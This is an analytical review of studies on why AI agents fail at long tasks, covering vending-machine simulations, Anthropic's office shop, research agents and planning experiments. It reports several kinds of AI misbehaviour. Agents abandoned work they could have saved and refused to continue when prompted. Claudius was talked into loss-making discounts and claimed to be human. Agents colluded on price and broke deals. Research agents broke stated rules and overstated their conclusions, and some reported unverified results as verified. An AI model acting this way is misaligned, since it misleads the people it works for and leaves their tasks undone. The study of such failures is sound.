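In the comments on his essay, Sotala suggested that reasoning models might learn to solve puzzles like his reliably without improving much at tasks that a program can't check. He had sometimes turned on Claude's extended thinking for fiction and noticed no clear difference. Ahuja and colleagues similarly found that o1 and o3-mini detected plot holes about as well when they reasoned for longer, and sometimes worse.

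Later evidence is less discouraging but harder to interpret. GPT-5 with reasoning had the lowest error rate of the 21 systems that Li, Guo and colleagues tested, but Doubao 1.6 Thinking did worse than GPT-4o, which doesn't reason before answering. These models also differ in many ways besides reasoning. In Wan and Chen's study, DeepSeek reasoned at much greater length than Luna when writing with a fact sheet, but its stories had about as many contradictions. None of these studies compared one model's stories at several levels of reasoning effort, as ARC Prize compared GPT-6 Astra's game results, and none included Astra or the other leading models of late 2026.

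Training for consistency may still be possible if a model does the checking. Wan and Chen tried this with Qwen3.5-4B, a small model that wrote chapters using the fact sheet. A chapter earned no reward if it was the wrong length or the model didn't finish updating the fact sheet. Otherwise, half of the reward depended on how accurate the updates were, a quarter on consistency with earlier chapters, and a quarter on writing quality. DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave all three scores.

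After 48 training steps, reported contradictions in 10,000-word stories fell from 15.6 to 12.1 per 10,000 words, and the quality score rose from 4.8 to 5.2. Most of the improvement came after step 32. The experiment was a single training run tested on 20 prompts. Another DeepSeek model judged the final stories, so Qwen may have partly learned to write what DeepSeek models prefer.

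## Running a business and doing research

A business has a clearer measure of success than a story, because its bank balance shows whether it is making money. But a bad decision may take weeks to affect the balance, and the balance doesn't show which decision was at fault. Feedback in research is also slow, and people disagree about what counts as a good result. If the failures in games come from weaknesses in the models, they should appear in business and research too. Agents doing this work mostly need to read text, so misread pictures are a less likely cause of failure than in games.

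### A simulated vending machine

In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025), the founders of the AI-agent testing company Andon Labs, had language models run a simulated vending machine. Each agent began with $500 and paid a $2 daily fee. It had to find wholesalers on the web, order goods by email, wait a few days for delivery, stock the machine, set prices and collect the cash. GPT-4o wrote the wholesalers' replies, and a formula calculated sales from the prices, the weather and the day of the week. Because a language model can't physically fill a machine, the agent instructed a second agent that stood in for an on-site worker.

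A run lasted up to 2,000 messages and ended early if the agent couldn't pay the fee for ten days in a row. The harness showed the agent only the latest 30,000 tokens of its history, but gave it a scratchpad and two databases for notes. The score was the agent's net worth, which counted cash and unsold stock.

None of the steps is difficult. One person with no preparation played for five hours and finished with $844. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged $2,218 over five runs, but in its worst run it sold nothing and ended with $476. o3-mini averaged $907. GPT-4o averaged $335, less than it would have had after 80 days of only paying the fee.

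Most of the failures began when the agent assumed that goods had arrived by the morning of the delivery date in the wholesaler's email. If the delivery was coming later that day, the worker reported that there was nothing to stock. The agent only had to wait or check the inventory again, but it often decided that something had gone badly wrong and spent the rest of the run on that problem.

In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet also misremembered the rules and thought it would fail after ten days without a sale. It announced that the business had closed, then noticed that its account was still being charged the daily fee and reported the fee to the FBI as a crime. When the harness prompted it to continue, it replied that the business no longer existed. It still had $476, enough to pay the fee for another 238 days.

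Other agents failed in different ways. Claude 3.5 Haiku checked its inventory once, just before a delivery, and concluded that the supplier had cheated it. It sent increasingly angry demands for a refund, eventually giving the supplier one second to pay. o3-mini began typing out its commands in the wrong format and did nothing useful for about 1,300 messages. Gemini 2.0 Flash gave up too, but hundreds of messages later it noticed that it had tried to stock its goods before the email about them arrived. It then filled the machine and made some sales.

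In the puzzle Bolt Unscrew, GPT-5.6 Sol kept playing boards it could no longer win. The vending agents made the opposite mistake and gave up on businesses they could easily have saved. In both cases, the agent settled on a wrong explanation for a failed action and didn't check it.

### Full memory and breakdown

Backlund and Petersson tested whether agents broke down because their input had grown too long. For nine models, they compared the average day sales stopped with the average day the agent's history reached the 30,000-token limit.

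| Model | Day sales stopped | Day history reached the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 102 | 51 |
| o3-mini | 86 | 52 |
| GPT-4o mini | 71 | 57 |
| GPT-4o | 65 | 50 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 50 | 47 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 35 | 33 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 25 | 111 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 15 | 9 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 8 | 32 |

The correlation between the two columns is only 0.167, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Backlund and Petersson take this as a sign that the breakdowns don't come from memory limits. But without one model, Gemini 2.0 Pro, the correlation is about 0.81. Even that wouldn't show that a full history causes breakdowns, because a model that does little each day will reach most events later.

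The dates are more useful evidence than the correlation. Claude's input stopped growing on day 51, but Claude kept selling for another 51 days on average, so growing input can't have made it stop. Losing information could have, because once the history is full, the harness drops an old message for every new one. Seven of the nine models stopped selling after that point, as we would expect if they were losing information they needed.

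The transcripts are better evidence that lost information wasn't the main cause. The agents had usually read the delivery email only a few days earlier, but they drew the wrong conclusion from it. GPT-4o mini also did worse when the harness kept 60,000 tokens in memory than when it kept 10,000, although this test used a weak model and only five runs per setting.

### A full year and more difficult suppliers

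Andon Labs has replaced the test with a harder version. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent now runs the machine for a simulated year and has to deal with dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who want refunds. The score is the money in the bank at the end, averaged over five runs.

In late September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* leaderboard with $15,515, followed by Claude Opus 5 with $11,182, Claude Opus 4.7 with $10,937, GPT-5.6 Sol with $9,619 and Grok 4.6 with $9,047. Andon Labs gives a margin of ±$1,074 for Astra. Whether that is a standard deviation or a standard error, Astra's runs must have varied far less than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's did in 2025. The best agents no longer seem to fail whole runs because they misread an email.

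The best models still make much less money than they could. Andon Labs estimates that a good strategy would earn about $63,000 in the year, four times Astra's result. The estimate is a calculation, $206 a day for 302 days, so it doesn't show that a person would do that well. But it suggests that how the models buy and set prices now holds them back more than losing track of the business does.

A final balance can't confirm this, because different mistakes can produce the same figure. *AutoVend* (2026), a newer benchmark in which agents run machines at several sites, makes this criticism of earlier tests and scores the work at each site separately. It also lists several other shop simulations from 2026, including Business Arena, which tries to trace each gain or loss to the action that caused it. That would be more useful for finding out why agents fail.

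Agents behave differently when they have rivals. Andon Labs put Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 in charge of competing vending machines and let them email one another under false names. According to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026), Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. The article reports that Opus 5 won with an average of $11,182. That is also its balance on the Vending-Bench 2 leaderboard, where each agent plays alone, so the figure may come from that test instead.

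### Claude's shop at Anthropic

Anthropic and Andon Labs also tried the idea with real goods and customers. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes how Claude 3.7 Sonnet, under the name Claudius, ran a small automated store in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. Its instructions were to make a profit by stocking popular products. Willison, in *Project Vend*, lists its tools, which included notes, web search, control over prices and the company's chat system for talking to customers.

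Claudius was good at finding suppliers for unusual requests, but it lost money. Employees talked it into giving steep discounts and selling tungsten cubes, small blocks of a very heavy metal, at a substantial loss. It once claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer. Anthropic wrote that it "would not hire Claudius" but thought a better set-up and better models would fix most of the problems.

Poor vision and a full context window don't explain the discounts. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) found the same behaviour in the company's other real deployments, where agents handled small tasks well but regularly put pleasing customers ahead of profit. One agent, for example, sold credits at its happy-hour price, which was effectively a loan on terrible terms. None of the agents had made a meaningful profit, even though staff regularly stepped in.

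This may be a failure of generalisation. Developers train models to help the person they are talking to, which is right in most conversations, but a shopkeeper should help customers only as far as the business can afford. An agent that had learned when to be helpful, as well as how, would have refused to sell the cubes at a loss. Vending-Bench would not have revealed this problem, because most of its simulated customers never speak to the agent.

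A second report, Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) of December, covered a new phase of the experiment. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* reports that newer models and tools had made the shop profitable, but that customers could still manipulate it and it still ran into legal trouble. A news site's summary of *Project Vend* lists these changes:

- Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5 replaced Claude 3.7 Sonnet.
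- Claudius got a customer database, a view of its inventory and web search, though it had already been able to search the web in the first phase.
- A second agent, Seymour Cash, became its chief executive.
- A third agent, Clothius, made merchandise.
- The business expanded to three locations.

Each change could have helped in a different way. The inventory view gives Claudius an accurate record of its stock, so it has less to keep track of. The customer database preserves information that would otherwise drop out of its context, and a chief executive might stop it from giving discounts. But Anthropic made these changes together, so we can't tell from the profit which ones mattered. Running the old model with the new tools, and the new model with the old tools, would have helped separate their effects.

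Evidence from another shop suggests that adding a chief executive isn't enough. The Wall Street Journal put a vending kiosk in its newsroom, with one agent to run it and another as chief executive. According to Futurism, the business started with $1,000 and went broke after ordering a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish. Both agents were language models, so the chief executive may have been as easy to persuade as the other agent.

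Futurism contrasts this with the later success of Claude Opus 4.6 on Vending-Bench 2. But the two tests had different customers as well as different models. The simulation includes dishonest suppliers and refund demands, but not an office full of people testing what they can get away with. Running the newsroom kiosk would be a fairer test of the newer model.

Andon Labs has since put an agent in charge of a whole shop. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) describes Andon Market in San Francisco, where Luna, an agent that runs on a Claude model, manages two human employees. The company gave Luna $100,000 and a corporate credit card, and signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month. The $100,000 would last about 13 months if it were spent only on rent. Luna's employees can handle goods and may catch some of its mistakes, which will make it harder to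 tell how much of any success is due to Luna.

### Research questions without published answers

Running a shop has a clear goal, but in open-ended research, part of the job is deciding what would count as a good answer. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on this kind of work. They used research questions from two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, an AI conference, but were not yet public, so the agents couldn't find the answers online or remember them from training. The researchers who wrote the papers then reviewed what the agents wrote.

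One question was how to describe and control the personas that language models take on. The other was how to detect when data in a table no longer resembles the data a model had been working from. Each agent used Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, including a one-day extension, and $3,000 to spend on the model. It also had computers for running experiments and full access to the web.

The agents did all the engineering without help. They ran hundreds of experiments, repaired crashed machines, and caught all five cases in which their assistant agents reported false results. Nine of the eleven collaborators who answered the researchers had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. But the authors rejected both papers, scoring the one on personas 2 out of 6 and the one on tables 1 out of 6.

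The authors thought that the agents' first ideas were reasonable and resembled the authors' own early approaches. But the agents tested these ideas on small sets of hand-picked or artificial data and dropped each one as soon as a test failed. The persona agent had planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on an approach after five. Because the agents started with their most ambitious ideas, dropping ideas this quickly left them with their weakest ones.

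The agent working on tables tried several ways to detect a change, failed, and then wrote a paper claiming that no such method could work. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called this "a huge leap". The agent had no option to report that it had failed, which may have led it to write a negative paper. But it had used only 40% of its budget for the model, so it had enough left to start again.

### Criticism that didn't change the plan

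Each agent could send drafts of its paper to an AI reviewer, which rejected all of the roughly fifteen versions and raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. The agents responded to this feedback by adding caveats, narrowing their claims, repeating experiments and correcting details, but neither went back to look for a fundamentally different approach after the early part of the run.

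This resembles the retries in Bolt Unscrew, where agents returned to the same dead end even with a record of how they had lost. That record gave missed clicks as the cause, so it couldn't have helped much. The research agents had much better criticism and still kept their plans, so better feedback alone is not enough, at least when the agent has to decide how to act on it.

Sol usually restarted in Bolt Unscrew once it knew the board was lost, but restarting may be harder in research for two reasons. The AI reviewer told the agents that their papers were weak, but not that their approach was beyond repair. Restarting a puzzle also takes one click, whereas a researcher who starts again needs a new idea. To test which reason matters more, someone could tell an agent halfway through that its approach has failed and that it must choose another. If the agent then found a good one, its main problem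 would have been recognising when to stop.

The AI reviewer's accuracy is also uncertain. Both papers deserved rejection, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have seemed just as accurate. The AI reviewer was too lenient, usually rating the papers a "weak reject" when the experts considered them clear rejections.

Lost information explains some of the other failures. The agents acknowledged rules on exploration time and paper length, then broke them later in the run. Both papers exceeded the nine-page limit, which would have disqualified them before review. A fault in the harness also restarted the agent's session 14 times in one run and five times in the other, removing some context each time. But the two papers were about equally bad, so the restarts probably weren't the main cause.

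Kirgis and colleagues repeated the experiment on tables with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's harness. Sol improved on the first agents by using real data in which a change had occurred, but its tests were still too small and its paper contained nothing new. It also made the opposite mistake with its budget, spending the whole $3,000 in just over two days with nearly 100 hours left.

The study has limits. It covers only two questions, and the reviewers, who had spent months on their own answers, knew that an AI had written the papers. Some of the core team are also known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. But the reviews were clear enough that a small bias probably wouldn't have changed the outcome. The cause is still uncertain, and the researchers disagree about whether the agents lacked creativity, reasoned badly or became too attached to their first conclusions.

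Newer models may do better, since the study included neither GPT-6 Astra nor Anthropic's strongest models. Kirgis and colleagues cite in support Epoch AI's finding that three models didn't improve over 30 games of *Earthborne Rangers*, even though they could take notes. But since Astra's release, according to Epoch AI, leading models have played better on average than the median person. Astra got many of its perfect scores, though, by exploiting one overpowered card, which Epoch AI banned in October. Finding that card was useful in the game, but it doesn't show that Astra would abandon a failing research plan.

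### OpenAI's own figures

OpenAI has published evidence from its own research teams, where agents work alongside people. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) announced on 6 September that the company had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". OpenAI defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI had met the goal "according to its own metrics".

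In the six months before the report came out, people stepped in to help the agents at least once during more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. If agents succeeded at 60% of these tasks, for example, they would have completed fewer than 30% without help. OpenAI also found that success rates generally rose between January and July for both shorter and longer tasks.

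A researcher may intervene to correct a serious mistake, to answer a question or because they have changed their mind about what they want, and OpenAI doesn't separate these cases. Someone who watches an agent closely may also interrupt it when it would have recovered without help. A better measure would count only the interventions that kept the task from failing, but someone would have to judge whether it would have failed without them.

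Another AI agent judged whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI excluded tasks whose outcome was uncertain. The figures therefore probably overrepresent work with a clear result, such as fixing a program. A task like the ones Kirgis and colleagues set, where experts need days to judge the answer, would be more likely to be excluded. Researchers also choose which tasks to give to agents, and they have good reason to keep for themselves the ones they expect agents to do badly.

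By mid-August, OpenAI's research teams were using 3.1 working days of agent time for every day of human work, but high-level planning made up only a tiny share of what the agents wrote. People still decided what to study and which results to pursue. This fits the two rejected papers, in which the agents did the engineering well but made poor choices about how to use it.

### How well games predict other work

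*The PokeAgent Challenge* (Karten, Grigsby and colleagues, 2026) is one of the few attempts to compare models' game results with their results on other tests. The models fought battles on Pokémon Showdown, a website where two players choose moves at the same time without knowing everything about each other's team. The harness described the game in text, so the models didn't need to read pictures. Each model's score was its expected chance of beating a randomly chosen opponent.

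Karten and colleagues compared these scores with BenchPress, a table of 83 models' results on 49 standard benchmarks. Most of the benchmark results are correlated. Two underlying factors account for more than 90% of the variation, and a model's results on five benchmarks are enough to predict its results on the other 44 to within about seven points.

Pokémon didn't fit this pattern, as the same two factors explained only 27% of the variation in the battle scores. The average rank correlation between Pokémon and the other benchmarks, ignoring its direction, was 0.45, and the highest was 0.77. Karten and colleagues conclude that battling is "nearly orthogonal" to standard tests, meaning almost unrelated.

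That conclusion is too strong. A rank correlation of 0.77 is fairly high, even if it is the best of 49. If the models' battle scores were unrelated to their other abilities, the average correlation with 16 models would be about 0.2, less than half of what the study found. Only 16 models appeared in both sets of results, so the estimates are rough. The data support the weaker conclusion that standard benchmarks predict success at Pokémon much less well than they predict one another.

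The comparison also can't show whether Pokémon predicts success at work, because BenchPress contains only benchmark scores. If standard tests miss some of what a job requires, a game that has little in common with them might measure the missing part or something else. Researchers would need game scores and work results for the same models to find out.

A few such pairs exist if Vending-Bench 2 counts as work. With the standard harness, Astra scored highest on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3, followed by Opus 5, Sol and Opus 4.7. Their order on Vending-Bench 2 is the same except that Opus 4.7 comes ahead of Sol. But two random rankings of four models would agree at least this closely one time in six. The sizes of the differences don't match, since Opus 5 scored more than 150 times as high as Opus 4.7 on the games but earned only 2% more on Vending-Bench 2.

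Individual failures carry over from games to other tasks better than scores do. Karten and colleagues describe weaker models that panic after a small mistake in a Pokémon battle and lose games they could still have won. The Vending-Bench agents reacted in much the same way to a late delivery. Agents also stick to failing approaches in puzzles, Pokémon and research. These similarities make it less likely that the failures come only from something peculiar to games, though they don't prove that the causes are the same.

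Games leave out several things that make work difficult. A puzzle's rules settle whether the player has won, but nobody could give the research agents a rule for recognising a good paper. An agent running a business also has to deal with customers who try to talk it into discounts, which doesn't happen in a puzzle. A bad move in Bolt Unscrew may leave the player stuck within a minute, whereas a researcher who chooses poor data may not find out until the reviews arrive. An agent that does well in games may therefore still fail at work, especially if it has never had to decide what its goal should be.

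An agent can also do badly in a game and be good at a job. Finding a tree in a Pokémon screenshot takes skill at reading coarse pictures and moving around a map, which few office tasks need. In a race to the first gym of *Pokémon Emerald*, Karten and colleagues found that models made almost no progress without a special harness. Harnesses designed for programming didn't keep them on track for thousands of steps either, although the same models could finish the route with a harness built for the game. People were already using these models to write software at the time.

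## Experiments that separate the explanations

A harness built for Pokémon can give a model a clearer view, better notes and help with routes at once, so the model's success doesn't show which of these it needed. Some researchers have built tasks in which they supply or damage one thing at a time. Others have labelled what went wrong in failed runs. The two methods often point to different causes.

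### Following a correct plan

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can carry out a plan they are given. The prompt contains a list of five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. On each turn the researchers name a word, and the model looks up its number and adds it to a running total. If the total is 12 and the next word is worth −30, the model should answer −18. The model has the plan and all the facts it needs, so its mistakes must come from carrying out the plan.

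The team first made models answer without reasoning. All but the two smallest models got the first turn right almost every time. But by turn 15, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs.

If errors simply compound, a model that gets each step right with probability p has an even chance of completing about ln 0.5 / ln p steps without a mistake, which is 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%. Sinha and colleagues use this to argue that a small gain in accuracy, which barely shows on short tests, can greatly lengthen the tasks a model can finish.

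But the models' accuracy fell as the conversation went on, even though each turn was scored only on whether the model added correctly to its previous total, right or wrong. The decline could have come from the growing length of the conversation or from the model's own mistakes building up in it. To separate the two effects, the team rewrote the model's earlier answers to control how many were wrong.

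Both effects were real. With an error-free history, models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, though the largest were nearly perfect. The more wrong answers the team put into the history, the worse every model did, including very large ones like Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. They attribute this to models learning to continue a text in the most likely way, since the most likely continuation of a text full of errors contains more errors.

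The effect disappeared when Qwen3 models reasoned before answering. At turn 100, they were about as accurate when every earlier answer was wrong as when every one was right. Their reasoning didn't refer back to their earlier answers. They didn't need those answers, because the conversation still contained every word and number and they could work out the total again. An agent playing *Pokémon Red* often can't do this, because its old screenshots are gone.

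Reasoning also let models do far more in one go. The researchers gave models many words at once and measured how many each could handle while getting the total right at least 80% of the time. GPT-5 could handle 2,176 words, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. Without written reasoning, none of the models tested, including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, could handle more than six.

This is strong evidence that a model can fail a long task even when its planning is sound, and it supports the view that compounding errors explain part of the collapse in Apple's puzzles. It is weaker evidence about open-ended work, because adding numbers has only one right answer at each step and a short program could do the whole task.

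### Looking ahead before choosing

An agent may also carry out each step correctly but choose the wrong steps. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) isolated this problem using knowledge graphs, networks whose points are people, places and things and whose links are facts about them. For example, to find the official language of the country where a film was made, an agent would move from the film to the country and then to the language. Every graph contained a path to the answer, and the agent could know exactly where each link led.

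The paper treats step-by-step reasoning as a greedy policy, which always takes the action with the best immediate score. It proves that such a policy can do arbitrarily badly. If the policy prefers action a to action b, there is a possible world where a leads to no reward and b leads to a reward of any size. Beam search, which keeps several of the best-looking partial paths, has the same weakness because it can drop the right path at the first step. Looking one step further ahead would avoid the failure in this example.

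The proof applies to any policy that ignores consequences, but it doesn't show that language models ignore them. A model can write "if I fill this hole, I will have none left" before it moves. Experiments are needed to find out whether models do this reliably.

The team's own method, FLARE, forces the agent to look ahead:

1. The language model proposes a limited number of actions.
2. A program simulates sequences of up to three actions. It favours actions that have done well so far, but also tries neglected ones, by choosing the action with the highest value of Q + c√(log N / (n + 1)). Here Q is the action's value so far, N is the number of visits to the position, n is the number of times the program has tried the action, and c controls how much it explores.
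3. The language model compares the simulated sequences and scores each as a whole.
4. The program uses each score to update the value of every action in the sequence, so a bad ending counts against the first move.
5. The agent takes the best first action, then plans again from its new position.

The table compares this with simpler methods. The accuracy figures are averages across four models in two agent frameworks on CWQ, the hardest of three question sets. The other columns combine results from several sets.

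| Method | Correct answers | Fell for a trap at the first step | Recovered after the first error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best immediate score | 59.8% | 55.6% | 5.4% |
| Beam search | 63.3% | 71.9% | 11.4% |
| Short lookahead | 66.5% | 23.6% | 22.4% |
| FLARE | 71.8% | 17.8% | 29.7% |

The traps were actions that looked best immediately but led to bad outcomes. The researchers selected them deliberately, so the figures don't show how common such traps are. In another test, the team forced every method to begin with the right action, and the methods then did about equally well. When forced to begin with the trap, they all failed. On these tasks, the first choice mattered more than anything the agents did later.

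The experiments tested two Llama models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, none of which reasons at length before answering. A result from ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, suggests that this matters. FLARE raised a standard agent's success rate from 61.3% to 77.8%. But reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, taught another agent to think before acting, and that agent reached 77.4% without any added search. The training seems to have given the model much of what FLARE supplied, which is hard to reconcile with Wang, Wu and colleagues' conclusion that better reasoning alone can't produce coherent planning.

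Lookahead also depends on knowing what an action will do. The knowledge graph specifies this exactly, but a player of Bolt Unscrew has to judge from a picture whether a board will fall. The gains on the graphs therefore show how lookahead can help an agent that already has an accurate model of its world.

### Inserting errors into a solution

*TopoBench* (Maniparambil, Hoehing and colleagues, 2026) tested which mistakes do the most damage by inserting them into partial solutions. The benchmark has six kinds of logic puzzle, written as text, which models must solve without code. The best model tested, GPT-5-mini, solved 24% of the hard puzzles.

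The error tests used DeepSeek V3.2 and two of the puzzles. In Bridges, the player connects numbered islands so that each has as many bridges as its number, no bridges cross, and all the islands are connected. In Undead, the player places monsters in a grid with mirrors so that the number visible from each edge matches a clue. The model received roughly the first 15% of a correct solution, with or without an inserted error, and had to finish the puzzle. Each version of the test used 300 puzzles.

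The next table gives the change in the share of puzzles solved, in percentage points. It also shows how often GPT-5-mini labelled each error in 455 of DeepSeek's failed attempts at five of the puzzle types.

| Error | What the researchers inserted | Share of failed attempts | Bridges | Undead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Committing to a wrong path | A wrong line of play in place of the correct start | 32% | −20.8 | −11.3 |
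| Breaking a rule | One illegal move, with no warning | 4% | −10.6 | −11.3 |
| Losing track of the board | Wrong drawings of the board beside a correct list of moves | 18% | −7.8 | −11.7 |
| Repeating the same reasoning | Two wrong attempts, each followed by a return to the correct position | 33% | No clear change | No clear change |

Repeated reasoning was common in failed attempts but did no measurable harm when inserted. Someone who read only the transcripts might have blamed it for many failures, although revisiting the same ideas is also a normal part of searching for a solution. On Bridges, the drop after a wrong drawing was not statistically significant, perhaps because the drawing contradicted the correct list of moves, which the model could still check, whereas an illegal move created no such contradiction.

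Maniparambil and colleagues stress how damaging rule-breaking is despite being rare, but its overall damage also depends on how often it occurs. If only 4% of failed attempts contain a broken rule, preventing all rule-breaking could rescue at most 4% of them, compared with 32% for wrong commitments. The true share may be higher, because GPT-5-mini could give each attempt no more than three labels. The inserted errors also differed in size, since a whole line of wrong play is a bigger mistake than one altered square, so the drops don't rank the causes fairly.

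The team also replaced the symbols in the puzzle grids with numbers separated by commas, which raised Gemini 3 Flash's success on Bridges from 58% to about 95%. The rules and the puzzles stayed the same, so the model must have had trouble reading the original grid. Poor perception can evidently affect text as well as pictures. But the same change lowered DeepSeek's success on Undead from 44% to 18%.

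In another test, DeepSeek could use tools that kept an accurate record of the board and listed the legal moves. It solved 25 of 50 hard Bridges puzzles with the tools and 20 without them, a difference that could easily be chance. Maniparambil and colleagues conclude that models have more trouble extracting the constraints from a grid than reasoning about them. The change of format supports this for Gemini on Bridges, but DeepSeek still failed half of the hard puzzles when the tools supplied the constraints, so extracting them can't have been its only problem.

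### Why studies of failed runs disagree

*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage*, whose benchmark is called HORIZON, concludes that planning and memory failures become dominant as tasks get longer. But in *OdysseyArena*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) found almost no planning failures when they labelled 47 failed runs by Gemini 3 Pro Preview by hand. They often gave a run several labels, and found poor exploration in 38 runs, memory limits in 27, useless repetition in 13 and an inability to plan in only 2.

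OdysseyArena hides the rules of its tasks. The agent has to trade shares that respond to hidden factors, run a power grid whose wind and solar output follows hidden cycles, repair a software project with hidden conflicts between packages, or turn on a set of lights whose switches affect one another according to unknown logic. Gemini succeeded on 44% of its attempts at the lights task, while people succeeded on 82%. When Xu and colleagues told the leading models the rules of that task, the models succeeded almost every time.

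That result explains why planning failures were so rare. Most of the difficulty lies in discovering how the switches work, and once an agent knows that, finding the right sequence is fairly easy. HORIZON instead lengthens tasks that a model can already do in short form, which gives an agent more parts to put in order and more instructions to remember. Each study found the kinds of failure that its tasks were likely to produce.

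The lights also differ from LongPuzzleBench, where a rule card barely raised the number of levels GPT-5.6 Sol completed. An agent that knows the rules of the lights can read their exact state from text, but an agent in Bolt Unscrew still has to interpret a picture and avoid dead ends.

The studies also use the word "planning" differently. HORIZON counts a single wrong action, such as a command with a syntax error, as a planning error, and gives the same label to two agents that messaged each other endlessly. Xu and colleagues put repeated useless actions in a separate category and seem to reserve "planning inability" for agents that can't form a high-level plan. But an agent that chooses a switch to learn as much as possible is also predicting the results of its actions, so many of the 38 exploration failures could count as planning failures under a broader definition.

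Some of the 27 memory failures may have come from the harness rather than the model. OdysseyArena's standard harness kept a record of the agent's actions and their results but discarded its earlier reasoning. The same kind of loss held back GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3.

The evidence that memory failures grow with length is also weaker than HORIZON's conclusion suggests. In their main breakdown, Wang, Bai and colleagues group failures by type of task, not by length. Memory limits, forgotten instructions and false assumptions together make up 27.5% of the failures in that breakdown. The study also defines memory limits and forgetting as problems found mainly in long tasks, so some of the increase follows from the definition. Counting the same labels at each task length, with the same harness, would be a better test.

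### How far to trust the labels

Two experts independently labelled 40 failed HORIZON trajectories, with an agreement of κ = 0.61. The statistic κ = (o − e) / (1 − e) corrects for chance agreement, where o is the observed agreement and e is the agreement expected from guessing. It is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when agreement is perfect. A κ of 0.61 is reasonable for a difficult judgement, but the experts still disagreed on many cases, and a sample of 40 is too small to estimate κ precisely.

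A language model then labelled the full set. In a check on 40 trajectories, its labels agreed with one human annotator's at κ = 0.84, which was higher than the agreement between the two humans. That may mean the model had picked up that annotator's way of using the categories. The result doesn't show that the model identified causes better than a second expert would.

The November 2026 study by Wang, Wen and colleagues used Claude to find the earliest error in each of 95 failed runs. In 88 of them, people had already marked the "decisive" step, the one whose correction would have prevented the failure. Claude chose the same step in 40 runs and a step within one of it in 52. Some disagreement is expected because the earliest error can come before the decisive one, but two careful readers of the same run can also disagree substantially about where it went wrong.

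Human labels can also miss the cause. In 26 of 58 runs in one part of the data, a content filter blocked a request from the agent in charge and the run crashed. In 25 of those, the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had written. The human labellers blamed one of the other agents in 21 of these 25 runs.

A label usually describes a symptom, which can have several causes. In 44 of the 95 runs, an agent checked a result and wrongly approved it. The original error was a wrong decision in 16 of these runs, an invented fact in another 16, and a garbled handover, a misread observation or a faulty brief in the rest. A checker that asked for sources might have caught the invented facts, but it wouldn't have helped an agent that had received the wrong task.

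The study's most useful finding is that agents often ignored evidence of their mistakes. Such evidence appeared in 68 of the 95 runs (72%). Agents never mentioned it in 41 of these, and in another 19 they acknowledged it and carried on. One agent noted that some distances were only "simulated" and still reported the locations as verified. In 34 runs, agents responded to a problem in some way, such as by making a new plan, but no response fully removed the original error. The new plan usually kept the false belief that had caused the problem.

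This points to poor self-assessment, and it is consistent with the research agents keeping their plans after receiving good criticism. But an annotator who knows that a run failed can easily pick out the one message that mattered. The agents read that message among many others, some of which may have been misleading. The study would be more convincing if it also measured how often agents in successful runs ignored similar evidence.

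### Training on one game and playing another

Finding out whether a model generalises requires changing what it trains on and then testing it elsewhere, so labels can't settle the question. *lmgame-Bench*, a set of well-known video games presented at ICLR 2026, reports that reinforcement learning on a single game also improved a model's results on games it hadn't trained on and on planning tasks outside the benchmark.

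This counts against the strictest version of the template account, in which training on one problem helps only with that problem. A larger gain is stronger evidence. One way to measure transfer is to divide the improvement on the new game by the improvement on the training game. If training raises a model's success rate from 20% to 80% on the training game and from 20% to 35% on the new one, the ratio is 15/60, so a quarter of the improvement carried over. A small gain might also come from something unrelated to planning, such as learning to give moves in the correct format. Training a second copy of the model on the format alone would show how much of the gain this explains.

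OdysseyArena's lights game generates new connections between the switches each time, so a model can't have memorised them. Leading models nearly always won when told the connections, so they could apply general logic to rules they had never seen. They did much worse when they had to work out the rules by experiment. Similarly, Inkling 2 Small did well on ARC-AGI-2's fixed examples and badly on ARC-AGI-3's games. On this evidence, "poor generalisation" is too broad a description, because models may generalise well when told the rules but poorly when they have to choose what to try.

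A gain in an unfamiliar game also doesn't always mean better generalisation. In a task with newly generated words and numbers, reasoning let Qwen3 models keep a running total without copying their past mistakes. The models hadn't seen those particular sums, but they already knew how to add, and reasoning helped them use that skill.

### Learning that lasts

A rival argument is that models mainly lack lasting learning. People gradually get better at a new job, but a language model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, usually stay fixed after release, so anything it learns on the job has to fit into its context window or its notes. Dwarkesh Patel (2025), in *Why I Don't Think AGI Is Right Around the Corner*, compares this to teaching the saxophone to a series of students, each of whom makes one attempt and is then replaced by a new student with only written instructions to learn from.

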